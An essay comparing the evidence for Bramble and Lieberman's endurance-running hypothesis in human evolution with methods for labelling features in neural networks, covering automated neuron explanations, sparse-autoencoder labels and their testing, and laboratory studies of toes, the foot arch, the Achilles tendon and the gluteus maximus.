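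The lesson about long legs also applies to trained networks. Suppose a weight helps a language model keep track of open punctuation. Using invented numbers again, a small increase in the weight raises the model's score for a correct closing bracket by 2 units and for a correct closing quotation mark by 1. The training text contains far more quotation marks than brackets, so each extra unit of score lowers the average loss by 0.8 for quotation marks and only 0.1 for brackets. The increase in the weight therefore lowers the loss by 0.8 through quotation marks and 0.2 through brackets. A researcher who tested the model on computer code would see a large effect on brackets and might conclude that the weight's function was to track them, although quotation marks accounted for four-fifths of the fall in loss that favored increasing the weight during training.

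This analogy is inexact in several ways. Arnold's quantities are statistical estimates from differences among many individuals, while the chain rule gives the exact slope for a single network. This difference is smaller than it looks, because *β* can also be read as a slope, as Arnold notes. It is the change in a population's average fitness as its average trait changes.

The responses differ more. In Arnold's theory, the change in the average traits from one generation to the next is **G***β*, where *β* now lists the selection on every trait and **G** describes inheritance. Without inherited variation, even strong selection changes nothing. If a farmer culls a completely inbred flock of chickens, the next generation will be the same. **G** also includes genetic links between traits, so selection on one can change another. Basic gradient descent has only the step size *η* in place of **G**,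 so each weight moves according to its own slope.

The chain rule also describes one weight at one moment, whereas a feature depends on many weights and on the whole of training. By the end of training, the slope may be almost zero even for a weight that the network's performance depends on heavily. The same problem arises in Arnold's theory. When a trait is at its best value, a slight change in either direction lowers fitness, but the slope at that point is zero, just as it is for a trait that has no effect on fitness. The two cases differ in curvature, which is how quickly fitness falls on either side, and Arnold later extended his scheme to include it.

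### Information, use and error

The selected-effects theory allows for malfunction, which is harder to explain with theories that ignore history. Garson gives the example of a crushed kneecap that no longer lets the knee extend. If "function" means only what a part's structure enables it to do, we can say that the kneecap has changed, but not that it is malfunctioning. The same difficulty arises for features. If a "deception" feature becomes active on an honest message, we want to be able to call that activation a mistake.

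Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) offers a way to say this without deciding whether training is selection. It proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a network represents some property of the input. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. Williams and colleagues explain that philosophers define a representation as an internal part whose function is to encode information and so guide behaviour. Calling something a feature in this sense is therefore a claim about its function.

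Researchers can test whether a network's activity contains information about a property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activity. For example, a probe might predict whether a word is a noun or a verb. If it succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activity contains that information, but the network might never use it.

To test whether the network uses information about a property, the researcher changes the activity so that it carries less of that information and checks whether the network does its task worse. Harding identifies two difficulties. The researcher doesn't know how the rest of the network reads the activity, so the change should reduce the information available to every probe that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the network. The change should also leave information about other properties intact, which is hard because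 the same activity carries information about many of them. For example, a model that correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us" may rely on the sentence's grammatical structure as well as on which nouns are singular. An intervention meant to remove information about which nouns are singular could also damage information about the structure, and the researcher would then credit the wrong property.

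The concept of misrepresentation is meant to explain failures. In one of Harding's imagined cases, a network wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. An obvious test is to change the network's activity so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the network then accepts the sentence, the suggestion gains support.

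In this account, the task sets the standard of correctness, and Harding simply specifies the task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. This avoids the dispute about populations, but it makes error relative to the chosen task. Language models are trained in several stages with different losses, and they also perform tasks nobody trained them for. A model that predicts a common misspelling may be succeeding at predicting text while failing at spelling.

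*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps close counterparts of the first two criteria, information and use, but drops the third, misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take up all three criteria. They argue that explanations of networks can be more than just-so stories because a network has internal steps that an explanation can match or fail to match. They are right about what a network does now, but an explanation that matched every step would still not show why training produced those steps.

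The idea that a feature can misrepresent its input is useful in practice because it makes a label easier to refute. Suppose a "deception" feature activates on a sincere apology. If the label is right, this is an error, and the model should treat the apology as deceptive and predict the next words badly. But if a researcher changes the label to "deception or apology", there is no error left to explain. A search for errors therefore tests the label only if the researcher commits to it before the search begins.

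## Evidence from form: the list of running traits and the labels given to features

The easiest evidence to gather for a function is a match between a part's form and a job it could do. An anatomist who sees a long, elastic tendon may suggest that it helps with running. An interpretability researcher who sees that a feature is most active on sentences about music labels it "music". Most of the 2004 case for endurance running relied on matches of this kind, as do the labels in public directories of neural features.

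### Twenty-six features of the skeleton

Bramble and Lieberman set out their case in a table of 26 features of the human skeleton. For each feature they give one or more roles, such as "energy storage", and the earliest hominin known to have it. They also code each feature as helping endurance walking, endurance running or both.

| What the feature helps | Number of features | Examples | Number with a question mark on the date |
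|---|---|---|---|
| Running only | 12 | Nuchal ligament, long Achilles tendon | 5 |
| Both, but running more | 10 | Short toes, larger leg joints | 1 |
| Running only in one role, both in another | 3 | Arch of the foot, narrow pelvis | 2 |
| Both, with neither ranked higher | 1 | Long legs | 0 |
| Walking only, or walking more | 0 | | |

The twelve running-only features include the shortened forearm, which Bramble and Lieberman's text describes as unrelated to walking.

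The zero in the last line reflects how Bramble and Lieberman built the list. The table's title restricts it to features "with cursorial functions", meaning functions in running, so a feature that helped only walkers could not have appeared. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 25 features out of 26 as a score for running against walking.

They explain roughly how they searched. They began with four demands that endurance running makes on a body (saving energy, withstanding impact, staying stable and shedding heat) and looked for features that would help meet each one. But they give no rule for deciding which distinctive human features to consider, and they do not list any that they rejected. This is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but someone who started from the demands of throwing or carrying would probably also find a list of features that seemed to fit.

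Some of the traits missing from the list appear in the article itself. According to its opening page, humans lack the long feet and short upper limb segments of most four-legged runners, and according to a later page, an upright neck is worse at stopping the head from pitching forward. Lacking a horse's feet should count at least a little against the hypothesis if sharing a ligament with horses counts in its favour.

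The table may also list one change several times, since it has separate entries for a narrow thorax, a narrow waist, a narrow pelvis and a tall, narrow body.

The table's codes compare running only with walking, so they don't distinguish endurance running from sprinting. The leg tendons may do so, since Lieberman told Science (2004) that recovering energy from them matters in endurance running but not in sprinting.

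The dates are weakest for the features that help only running, which are the ones the argument most needs. Five of these twelve features have a question mark by their date, compared with one of the ten that help both walking and running but running more. One of the twelve, the shorter neck of the thigh bone, is known only from *Homo sapiens*, which is far too late for a change that supposedly happened about two million years ago. Bramble and Lieberman add that this feature gives some hip muscles worse leverage and "might" help running by reducing how much the bone bends.

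### The neck, the buttocks and the shoulders

According to the Harvard News Office (2004), the argument about the nuchal ligament began when Lieberman was testing pigs on a treadmill and Bramble told him that they run badly because they have no nuchal ligament. The proposed mechanism is that a runner's head tends to topple forward each time a foot hits the ground, and the elastic ligament could hold it back.

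Bramble told Science that the ligament "has repeatedly evolved in animals that run". This is an argument from convergence, the independent evolution of similar parts in separate lineages. Convergence can be strong evidence, because the same part is unlikely to keep evolving in runners by accident. But if dogs and horses both inherited the ligament from a common ancestor, they count as one case. Bramble and Lieberman do not say how many times the ligament arose. The argument also depends on how many good runners lack it and how many poor runners have it.

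Early *Homo* probably didn't need the ligament to hold up a heavy head, as elephants do. The earliest sign of the ligament is on a skull usually assigned to *Homo habilis*, and Bramble and Lieberman note that the major increases in brain size came after early *Homo* appeared. The face was also getting shorter. The comparison with elephants therefore weakens the general rule that the ligament is evidence of running, but it doesn't offer a very good alternative explanation for the ligament in humans.

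The gluteus maximus, the large muscle of the buttock, has better support because researchers had recorded its activity. It contracts strongly in running at all speeds but not in walking on level ground. *Homo erectus* had a larger area on the pelvis where the muscle attached, and Bramble and Lieberman infer that a bigger muscle stopped the trunk from pitching forward. *The human gluteus maximus and its role in running* later compared the muscle's activity in walking and running more fully. The recordings don't rule out a role in climbing hills or sprinting, because the walking was on level ground and the muscle works hard at every running speed, including a sprint.

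Running requires the shoulders to turn independently of the head. A walker always has one foot on the ground, so the hip muscles on that side can resist the twist that the swinging leg gives to the trunk. A runner in mid-air has nothing to push against, so the chest and arms have to turn the other way to cancel the twist while the head keeps facing forward. Chimpanzees would find this difficult, because several strong muscles tie their high, shrugged shoulders to the head and neck. In humans, only part of one muscle, the trapezius, still connects the shoulders to the head.

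Bramble and Lieberman argue that the chimpanzee arrangement helps in climbing and does not obviously hinder walking, so a change in walking would not explain why humans lost it. But they add, in brackets, that separating the head from the shoulders may help in throwing. Throwing is a serious rival explanation because nothing about the form of the shoulder favours running over it. The table has no code for throwing. Bramble and Lieberman are also unsure when the change happened, and say only that *Homo* "possibly" differed from *Australopithecus* here.

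### The case against walking alone

In 2004 the usual view was that the body of *Homo* had evolved for walking long distances in open country. Bramble and Lieberman acknowledge that other researchers had explained longer legs, larger joints, narrower waists and shorter toes this way. But they argue that walking cannot explain the whole set of traits, which also includes the leg springs, a muscle that is barely used when walking on level ground, and shoulders that turn independently of the head.

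They also argue that running produces much more heat and harder impacts than walking, so large joints and good cooling would be useful to a walker but essential to a distance runner. They add that some changes, including the shorter forearm and the freed shoulders, would have made early humans worse at climbing without making them better at walking, so these changes must have had some other benefit that outweighed this loss.

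The reasoning works as an argument against walking as the only cause, but it is weaker as an argument for running because it doesn't rule out other explanations, including throwing. The disadvantage to climbers would also have been small if early *Homo* already climbed little. Other researchers had explained the narrow waist by walking, but Bramble and Lieberman code it as useful only in running.

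Bramble and Lieberman's article is a review, and its figures come from earlier work. Researchers had estimated that the leg's springs save about half the energy of running, and that the arch of the foot returns about 17 per cent of the energy of each step. Another experiment had found that moving 3.6 kilograms from a runner's ankles to the hips reduced the energy used in slow running by 15 per cent. For many of the other features, Bramble and Lieberman give a mechanical reason, sometimes supported by a measured force, but no measurement of how much the feature improves running.

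Even a good measurement may not measure the trait on the list. The ankle experiment supports the claim that short toes and compact feet save energy, but it used 3.6 kilograms, far more than the difference between human and chimpanzee feet. Feet make up 9 per cent of leg mass in humans and 14 per cent in chimpanzees. In a 65-kilogram person, whose legs weigh about 19.5 kilograms, chimpanzee proportions would add roughly one kilogram. If energy use rises in proportion to the added mass, that kilogram would increase the energy needed for running by about 4 per cent. This is still a useful saving, but it is much smaller than the figure in the article suggests, and the toes account for only part of it.

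Bramble and Lieberman stated their conclusion fairly carefully. They called it reasonable to hypothesise that *Homo* evolved to travel long distances by both walking and running, and said that new fossils were needed to determine whether the two abilities arose together or running came later.

### How a language model writes a label

Labels for neural features went through a similar stage, in which researchers proposed functions much faster than anyone could check them. People used to write the labels by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the job for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. Their method had five steps:

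1. Run a large amount of text through GPT-2 and record how active the neuron is on each token, which is a word or piece of a word.
2. Pick out excerpts on which the neuron is most active.
3. Show these to GPT-4, with the neuron's activity beside each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
4. Give GPT-4 the description and some text with the activity hidden, and ask it to predict the activity on each token.
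5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

The correlation is the label's score. If *a* is the real activity on a token, *s* is the simulated activity, and a bar marks an average over all the tokens, then

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²]

A score of 1 means the simulated activity rises and falls exactly in step with the real activity, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

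This improved on the table of running traits in one important way, because every label was tested by the predictions made from it. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. It also warned that the labels describe only a correlation with the input. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might help the model write a capital letter next, or it might help count sentences. In either case, it would get the label "full stops" and the same score.

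A less obvious problem is that the text on which GPT-4 made its predictions could miss errors in a label. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out that each score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random. They imagine a neuron that responds to "2000" but not to "2001", with the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is half wrong, but the score will reveal this only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent.

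### Testing labels on other text

Huang and colleagues therefore tested labels on text chosen to expose errors. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent. For each neuron, they had a language model write sentences containing words that fit the label, and they also collected sentences that activated the neuron.

Even for the best labels, on average only 64% of the examples that fitted the label activated the neuron (precision), and only 50% of the examples that activated the neuron fitted the label (recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

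The labels did better than labels paired with neurons at random, which scored zero on a measure that combines precision and recall. But among these 300, the original score did not predict which labels were more accurate, since its correlation with the combined measure was −0.1. Huang and colleagues also found little evidence that the neurons affected the model's answers in the way the labels implied.

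A label can also depend on which collection of text the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched three collections for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. In questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had searched only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear and confident label.

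Neuron 221 was not unusual, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections. People's readiness to see patterns does not fully explain these findings. Two annotators who did not know which sets of sentences were random both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14 per cent of the random sets.

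Their main explanation is that BERT represents each sentence as a point, with sentences on similar subjects close together. The ten points furthest in some direction will often be neighbours, so they will often share a subject, whether or not the direction is related to it. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the same direction picks out different neighbours in another collection. The researchers saw the same thing with directions they had picked at random.

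The same problem arose with the elephant and the horse. A pattern found in one group of animals or one collection of text is much more convincing if it also appears in others that the researcher did not use to find it.

### Strong and weak activations

The inputs that activate a feature most strongly can mislead researchers even within a single collection. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 excerpts out of a million. A researcher reads the 20 on which it is most active, finds that all of them are about nuclear weapons, and labels the feature "nuclear weapons". Of the other 980 excerpts, 180 are also about nuclear weapons, but 800 are about other kinds of war. Only a fifth of the active excerpts fit the label, so a random sample of 20 of them would have contained about four that did.

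The researcher could try a broader label. Suppose the million excerpts include 250 about nuclear weapons and 20,000 about war and weapons of any kind.

| Label | Excerpts that fit it | Share of these that activate the feature (precision) | Share of active excerpts that fit the label (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nuclear weapons" | 250 | 200 of 250 (80%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| "War and weapons" | 20,000 | 1,000 of 20,000 (5%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |

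The narrow label misses most of what activates the feature, and the broad one predicts activity in 19,000 places where the feature is inactive. A test with five top excerpts and five random ones would seldom expose the narrow label, because the chance that the random five include any of the 800 cases that label misses is about 0.4 per cent.

Weak activations can matter more than strong ones if they occur often enough. If activity averages 10 on the top 20 excerpts, 4 on the other 180 about nuclear weapons and 2 on the 800 that do not fit the label, the totals are 200, 720 and 1,600. Nearly two-thirds of the feature's activity therefore occurs on text that its label does not describe. Similarly, the small effects of walking may have mattered more than the large effects of running for early humans who seldom ran but walked all day.

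The numbers above are invented, but real networks show the same pattern. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes an image-recognition network with a neuron that responds most strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs. Labelling methods that looked only at the neuron's strongest activations missed its response to dogs.

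In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues examined features of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and had another Claude model rate how well about 1,000 activating excerpts fitted each label. Excerpts with weaker activations often still involved related ideas or a more general version of the labelled idea, and the researchers did not expect very weak activations to mean much. They may be right, but whether weak activity matters depends on how it affects the rest of the network, which reading excerpts cannot show. They also chose their example features for having straightforward interpretations.

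### Current labelling methods

The obvious remedy is to also show the labelling model some weaker activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing the examples the model sees. Labels written from the strongest activations were concise and specific, but their accuracy fell sharply on weaker ones. Labels written from the whole range lost less accuracy but were sometimes too broad to be informative, like "war and weapons" above.

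Several methods from 2026 combine the strongest examples with examples from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest and five from each quarter of the range. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's. Some of the test excerpts are deliberately hard, activating a similar feature but not the one being labelled. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also shows the labelling model some documents that do not activate the feature, then asks it to predict how strongly new documents will activate the feature. Both are much better tests of a label than reading the 20 strongest examples.

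However, Neuronpedia, a public directory of neural features and one of the most widely used tools, still serves labels written the older way, from the examples that activate each feature most strongly. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested some of these labels on translations. He selected features of Google's Gemma 3 that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described the subject matter. If such a label is right, the feature should also respond to the same sentence in Serbian.

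In one late layer, the features missed 7.3 per cent of English paraphrases and 30.1 per cent of Serbian versions. Serbian has two alphabets, and a sentence can be converted letter by letter from one to the other without changing its wording, but the features missed 34.6 per cent of sentences in Cyrillic and 25.6 per cent in Latin script. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except the Cyrillic Serbian one. Karne measured activity only at the last token of each sentence, so some of these features may have been active earlier. But that would not easily explain why the gap between the alphabets grew in later layers. This is a practical problem for anyone who relies on a "deception" feature as an alarm, because a label that is accurate in English does not show whether the feature also works in Serbian.

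The scores also need checking. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model reads a label and an excerpt with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen (2026) noticed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the software behind Neuronpedia's stored tests marked more tokens in excerpts that did not activate the feature. In excerpts that did, it marked only the strongly active tokens, about 1.9 on average. In the others, it marked a number based on all active tokens, including weak ones, which came to about 3.6.

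A rule that was given this second number and only counted the marks was right 96.9 per cent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of excerpt. The language models that were given the labels were right 83.8 per cent of the time. On new features, a version of the rule without the number in advance was right 90.2 per cent of the time, against 84.4 per cent for the language models.

This shows that a high score on these tests is not, by itself, evidence that the label is good. It does not show that the language models were counting marks, because the score of the one model Chen retested hardly changed when he removed the clue. Nor did he find that published rankings of features were wrong. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that procedural choices, such as the text collection and the labelling model, together affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did.

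Language models now write most labels and also score them, so in *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) want to bring people back into the process. Their software compares labels from three models for each feature and sends the doubtful cases to a human reviewer, who decides whether the label has missed a pattern or the feature has no coherent pattern. A single score cannot distinguish these two cases. Agreement between the models is useful but limited because they may share the same biases, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

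### Features that seem to detect reasoning

Labels are hardest to trust when they name something abstract. Several research groups have compared a model's activity on worked solutions with its activity on other text to look for features that detect reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, suspected that many such features respond to words common in worked solutions, such as "wait" or "therefore".

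Their mathematical reason for the suspicion was the autoencoder's sparsity penalty. If the entries are at right angles to one another and have length one, the best activity *f* for each entry is the value that minimises (*h* − *f*)² + *λ*|*f*|, where *h* is the amount of the original activity in that entry's direction. This value is *h* − *λ*/2 when *h* is larger than *λ*/2, and zero when *h* is positive but smaller.

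Suppose the word "wait" always produces an activity of 1 in a single direction, while the reasoning, which takes a different form in every problem, produces 0.1 in each of 100 directions. The two are equally large overall, since 100 × 0.1² = 1². With *λ* = 0.4, the autoencoder keeps 0.8 of the activity from the word and none from the reasoning. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for what they present as a simplified model of what autoencoders do.

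The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Each took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, then inserted into the web text a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became noticeably more active, counting small effects. In the 14 combinations that used the three main models, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect.

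They then examined 248 features that had passed this test. A language model guessed what each feature responded to, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that it should not activate the feature. It had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind. None of the features passed this second test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", regardless of what came next.

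This is good evidence against the label "reasoning" for these features, but the second test was very strict. A feature that tracked reasoning in almost all ordinary text could still fail if a determined opponent found a few odd exceptions. The result also applies only to single features, and Ma and colleagues say a model might represent reasoning across many features.

### What a match of form can rule out

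Ma and colleagues started from the same kind of match that Bramble and Lieberman used, and treated it as a guess. A match can suggest a function, and a mismatch can sometimes rule one out. If a feature stays active when the reasoning is removed and only the phrase "Let's break down" remains, it doesn't detect reasoning. If an *Australopithecus* skull had the mark of a nuchal ligament, the ligament could not have first evolved for running in *Homo*.

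But a trait's form can't show which of two functions it serves if both need the same form. Shoulders that turn freely, for example, suit both running and throwing. Similarly, the inputs that activate a feature may reveal little about how the feature affects the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words related to reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. *From Input to Output* (2026) discusses a "cat" feature whose label correctly describes the text that activates it but not its effect, which is to make the model's output more affectionate.

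Looking for a mismatch is also easier in interpretability than in anatomy. A researcher who doubts a label can write a hundred new sentences in an afternoon and see which activate the feature. An anatomist who doubts the running explanation of the nuchal ligament can examine more species of mammal, but has to wait for new fossils of early *Homo*. It is more practical to choose a trait that living people still have and measure what it does when they run.

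## Laboratory measurements of the running traits

Researchers can test a trait in living people by comparing people who differ in it, or by changing it in the same person and measuring the effect. Bramble and Lieberman's argument depends on many of the traits helping more in running than in walking, so the most useful experiments measure both gaits.

### Short toes

Human toes are unusually short. The third toe averages 40.5 millimetres in people and 65.4 in chimpanzees, according to *Walking, running and the evolution of short toes in humans* (Rolian et al., 2009). Relative to body size, the toes of one *Australopithecus afarensis* specimen were 38 per cent longer than ours.

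Rolian and colleagues explain the possible advantage by leverage. Late in a step, the heel is off the ground and the tips of the toes press down. The ground pushes back and tends to bend the toes upwards at their base, and the muscles that curl the toes have to resist. The force they need is roughly

*F*ₘ = *F* · *d* / *r*

where *F* is the push of the ground, *d* is its distance from the joint at the base of the toe, and *r* is the distance from that joint to the tendon. If *d* grows by 20 per cent and nothing else changes, *F*ₘ grows by 20 per cent too. Running should make long toes a bigger problem, because the ground pushes two to four times as hard as in walking and the other foot is in the air.

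To test this, Rolian and colleagues had 25 people walk and run barefoot across plates that recorded force and pressure while cameras tracked their feet. They calculated how hard the toe muscles worked and compared people with longer and shorter toes, allowing for differences in body mass, time on the ground and the angle of the foot. In running, toe length correlated at 0.71 with the muscles' impulse, which is their force added up over the time the foot is down. In walking the correlation was 0.16, which could easily be chance. For peak force the correlations were closer, at 0.61 in running and 0.40 in walking. The researchers did not test statistically whether the two gaits differed, and with 25 people a gap of that size could also be chance.

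According to the article's summary, toes only 20 per cent longer than average would double the impulse and the mechanical work. Most of the article's estimates are lower. For an otherwise average runner, lengthening the big toes from 69 to 84 millimetres, an increase of 22 per cent, raises the impulse by about half and the work by 38 per cent. Only the estimates for the four smaller toes are close to a doubling, and these are the least certain.

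The experiment did not measure energy use, but a rough calculation suggests that toe length has only a small effect on it. The shortest and longest toes in the sample differ by 9.9 joules of work per step, or about 7.6 kilojoules over the 770 steps in a kilometre. At the cost of transport that Carrier gave, a runner of average mass for the sample uses about 310 kilojoules per kilometre, so the extra work is about 2.5 per cent of the total. The true increase in energy use could be higher or lower, because a muscle's energy use does not closely follow the work it does. Rolian and colleagues also suggest that long toes could cause more injuries over long distances. This may matter more than the extra energy, but they did not test it.

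Other researchers doubt that short toes are better. *Human foot form and function* cites two studies in which longer toes seemed to benefit sprinters and endurance runners. These studies also found larger turning forces at the toe joints, but concluded that they let the calf muscles work with better gearing. Toe length probably matters in running, but it is less clear which length is best.

### The arch of the foot

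The arch flattens when a runner's weight comes down on the foot and springs back as the foot leaves the ground. The 17 per cent return that Bramble and Lieberman cited comes from *The spring in the arch of the human foot* (1987), in which Ker, Bennett and Bibby applied the loads of running to feet from cadavers. Tests on cadavers' feet cannot measure how much more energy a living runner would use without the spring. Stearne, McDonald and colleagues therefore stopped the arch from moving in 17 male runners in *The Foot's Arch and the Energetics of Human Locomotion* (2016).

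Stearne and colleagues made two pairs of stiff insoles for each man from scans of his feet. One pair filled the arch and the other was five millimetres lower. The men had two weeks to get used to them, then walked and ran on a treadmill in thin shoes while the researchers measured their oxygen use. Lead weights on the laces kept the weight of the foot the same with and without insoles. At 9.7 kilometres an hour on the level, the insoles that filled the arch reduced its compression by 79 per cent and raised the energy used per kilometre by 6 per cent. The researchers had expected a smaller effect than Ker's 17 per cent because their runners were slower and so loaded the arch less.

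The researchers included the lower insole to test whether runners used extra energy because insoles make running awkward. If so, they should have used more energy with the higher insole than with the lower one. If they used extra energy because the arch had lost its spring, the two insoles should have had about the same effect, because the arch stores most of its energy in the last quarter of its compression. The lower insole reduced compression by only 61 per cent but removed an estimated 82 per cent of the energy the arch returns, and the researchers detected no difference in runners' energy use between the two insoles. With 17 runners, they could have missed a small difference, but the result fits a lost spring better than it fits awkwardness.

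The full insole had no detectable effect on the energy used in walking. This comparison is slightly biased against walking, because the researchers deliberately chose a speed, 4 kilometres an hour, at which the arch compresses very little. The insoles may also have helped walkers by making the foot stiffer. Tang and Beck (2026), in *Foot-stiffening socks reduce the metabolic cost of walking*, found that socks that stiffened the arch reduced energy use in walking by 2 per cent. The insole might therefore have removed a small benefit from the spring and added a similar one from stiffness. The spring does seem to matter more in running, but walkers may still benefit from an arch.

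The insoles also did not clearly increase the energy needed to run up a three-degree slope. An uphill runner's muscles have to do extra work to lift the body, and energy stored from the previous landing cannot supply it. Early *Homo* did not live only on flat ground, so the average energy saving from the spring would have been lower than the treadmill figure.

In *The functional importance of human foot muscles for bipedal locomotion*, Farris, Kelly and colleagues (2019) blocked the nerve supply to the small muscles in the sole, then had people walk and run on a treadmill in a safety harness. Glen Lichtwark, one of the researchers, told the University of Queensland that running this way "feels a little like running on stumps". *Step forward in understanding human feet* (2019) reports that the arch stayed as stiff as before, but the front of the foot no longer stiffened enough for a normal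 push-off.

Both experiments are ablations on a living body, and each removed only one function. The insoles stopped the arch from moving, and the nerve block stopped its muscles from working. Together, the results suggest that the arch's spring depends mainly on passive tissue such as ligaments.

Lichtwark also said that the results gave an insight into how the foot muscles "adapted to allow humans to be economical runners". The measurements do not support this well. The block weakened push-off in walking as well as in running and, according to the dataset summary, did not raise the cost of transport. People took quicker steps and did more of the work with their hips.

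The hips may have hidden a real contribution from the foot by compensating for its loss. *A dynamic foot model for predictive simulations of human gait* describes a simulation of walking with the same muscles nearly switched off. Total energy use rose by only 0.3 per cent, because the foot muscles used much less energy and nearly every other muscle used more. Unchanged total energy use is therefore weak evidence that a part does nothing.

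### The Achilles tendon

Bramble and Lieberman listed a long Achilles tendon as a feature that helps only running. Two later studies looked at the tendon's leverage, which depends on how far behind the ankle joint it pulls. A tendon on a short heel has less leverage, so it has to pull harder and should stretch more. Foster, Block and colleagues (2021), in *Shorter heels are linked with greater elastic energy storage*, measured 24 people at speeds from walking to sprinting and found that those with shorter heels stored more energy.

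A tendon that stores more energy does not necessarily save the runner energy, because the calf muscle uses energy to pull on it. *How do differences in Achilles' tendon moment arm lengths affect muscle-tendon dynamics* reports that in recreational runners at 9 kilometres an hour, the tendon returned less energy than the muscle used to load it. It also cites a study in which runners whose tendons had more leverage used less energy, especially at higher speeds. Neither study compared people with long and short tendons, so the effect of tendon length, the trait on the list, remains largely untested.

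### Heels on the ground and long legs

Most mammals that run fast or economically keep their heels off the ground. Humans, like other great apes, put their heels down, which seems odd in an animal built for distance running. In *The influence of foot posture on the cost of transport in humans*, Cunningham and colleagues (2010) measured the oxygen use of 11 people walking normally, with their heels about a centimetre off the treadmill, and with their heels as high as possible. Raising the heels a centimetre increased the energy used per kilometre by 53 per cent, and raising them fully increased it by 83 per cent.

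The researchers tested some of the more mundane explanations for why walking with raised heels takes more energy. Walking on the balls of the feet made people take 7.6 per cent more steps, but when ten people walked normally at a step rate 10 per cent above their usual one, their energy use barely changed. Poor balance accounted for only about 2 per cent of the energy used to walk with raised heels. Leverage at the ankle is a more likely cause. With the heel up, the force from the ground acted 40 per cent further from the joint, so the calf had to resist a greater turning force. Raised heels also disrupted the pendulum motion that saves energy during walking.

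The same people then ran both ways at up to four speeds, and raising the heels did not clearly change the energy they used at any of them. Because only six to ten people ran at each speed, the study could have missed a difference of a few per cent, but it is very unlikely to have missed one of 53 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues think that our ancestors inherited the heel-down foot from apes that lived in trees and kept it because it reduced the energy needed for walking. They do not conclude that humans are more specialised for walking than for running. *Heel-strike mechanics reveal evolutionary trade-offs in hominin bipedalism* gives selection for walking a larger role in the foot's evolution. It reports that chimpanzees often land on the middle of the foot even when they can land on the heel, and argues that hominins evolved special anatomy for hard heel landings. Usherwood, Channon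 and colleagues (2012), in *The human foot and heel–sole–toe walking strategy*, also think that a stiff foot, with the heel behind the ankle and the toes in front, suits energy-efficient walking.

*The collisional geometry of economical walking* compares human feet with the feet of ostriches and horses and the artificial blades of sprinters. These are all light and very elastic, and human feet look much less specialised for running. This argument from form has the usual weakness of such arguments, but it uses some of the evidence that Bramble and Lieberman's table left out.

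Cunningham and colleagues cite several earlier studies, some by the anthropologist Karen Steudel-Numbers and one by Pontzer, as evidence that longer legs make both walking and running more economical. Bramble and Lieberman agreed, so there is little dispute about what long legs do now.

### The gluteus maximus

In 2004 the gluteus maximus was among the best-supported running traits, but it has since become one of the most disputed. In *The human gluteus maximus and its role in running*, Lieberman and colleagues placed electrodes over the muscle in nine Harvard students who regularly ran long distances. The students walked at up to 7.2 kilometres an hour and ran at 7.2 to 14.4, so the two gaits could be compared at the same speed.

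At 7.2 kilometres an hour, the muscle's peak activity was about 50 per cent higher in running than in walking. Speed had a larger effect, with activity rising about 2.5-fold when the students doubled their walking speed and about twofold when they doubled their running speed. Activity therefore rose roughly 7.5-fold (2.5 × 1.5 × 2) between a slow walk and a fast run, and only the factor of 1.5 came from the change of gait. Walking up a slope raised activity only slightly, which counts against the idea that the muscle is large to help with walking uphill, though the slope was not very steep.

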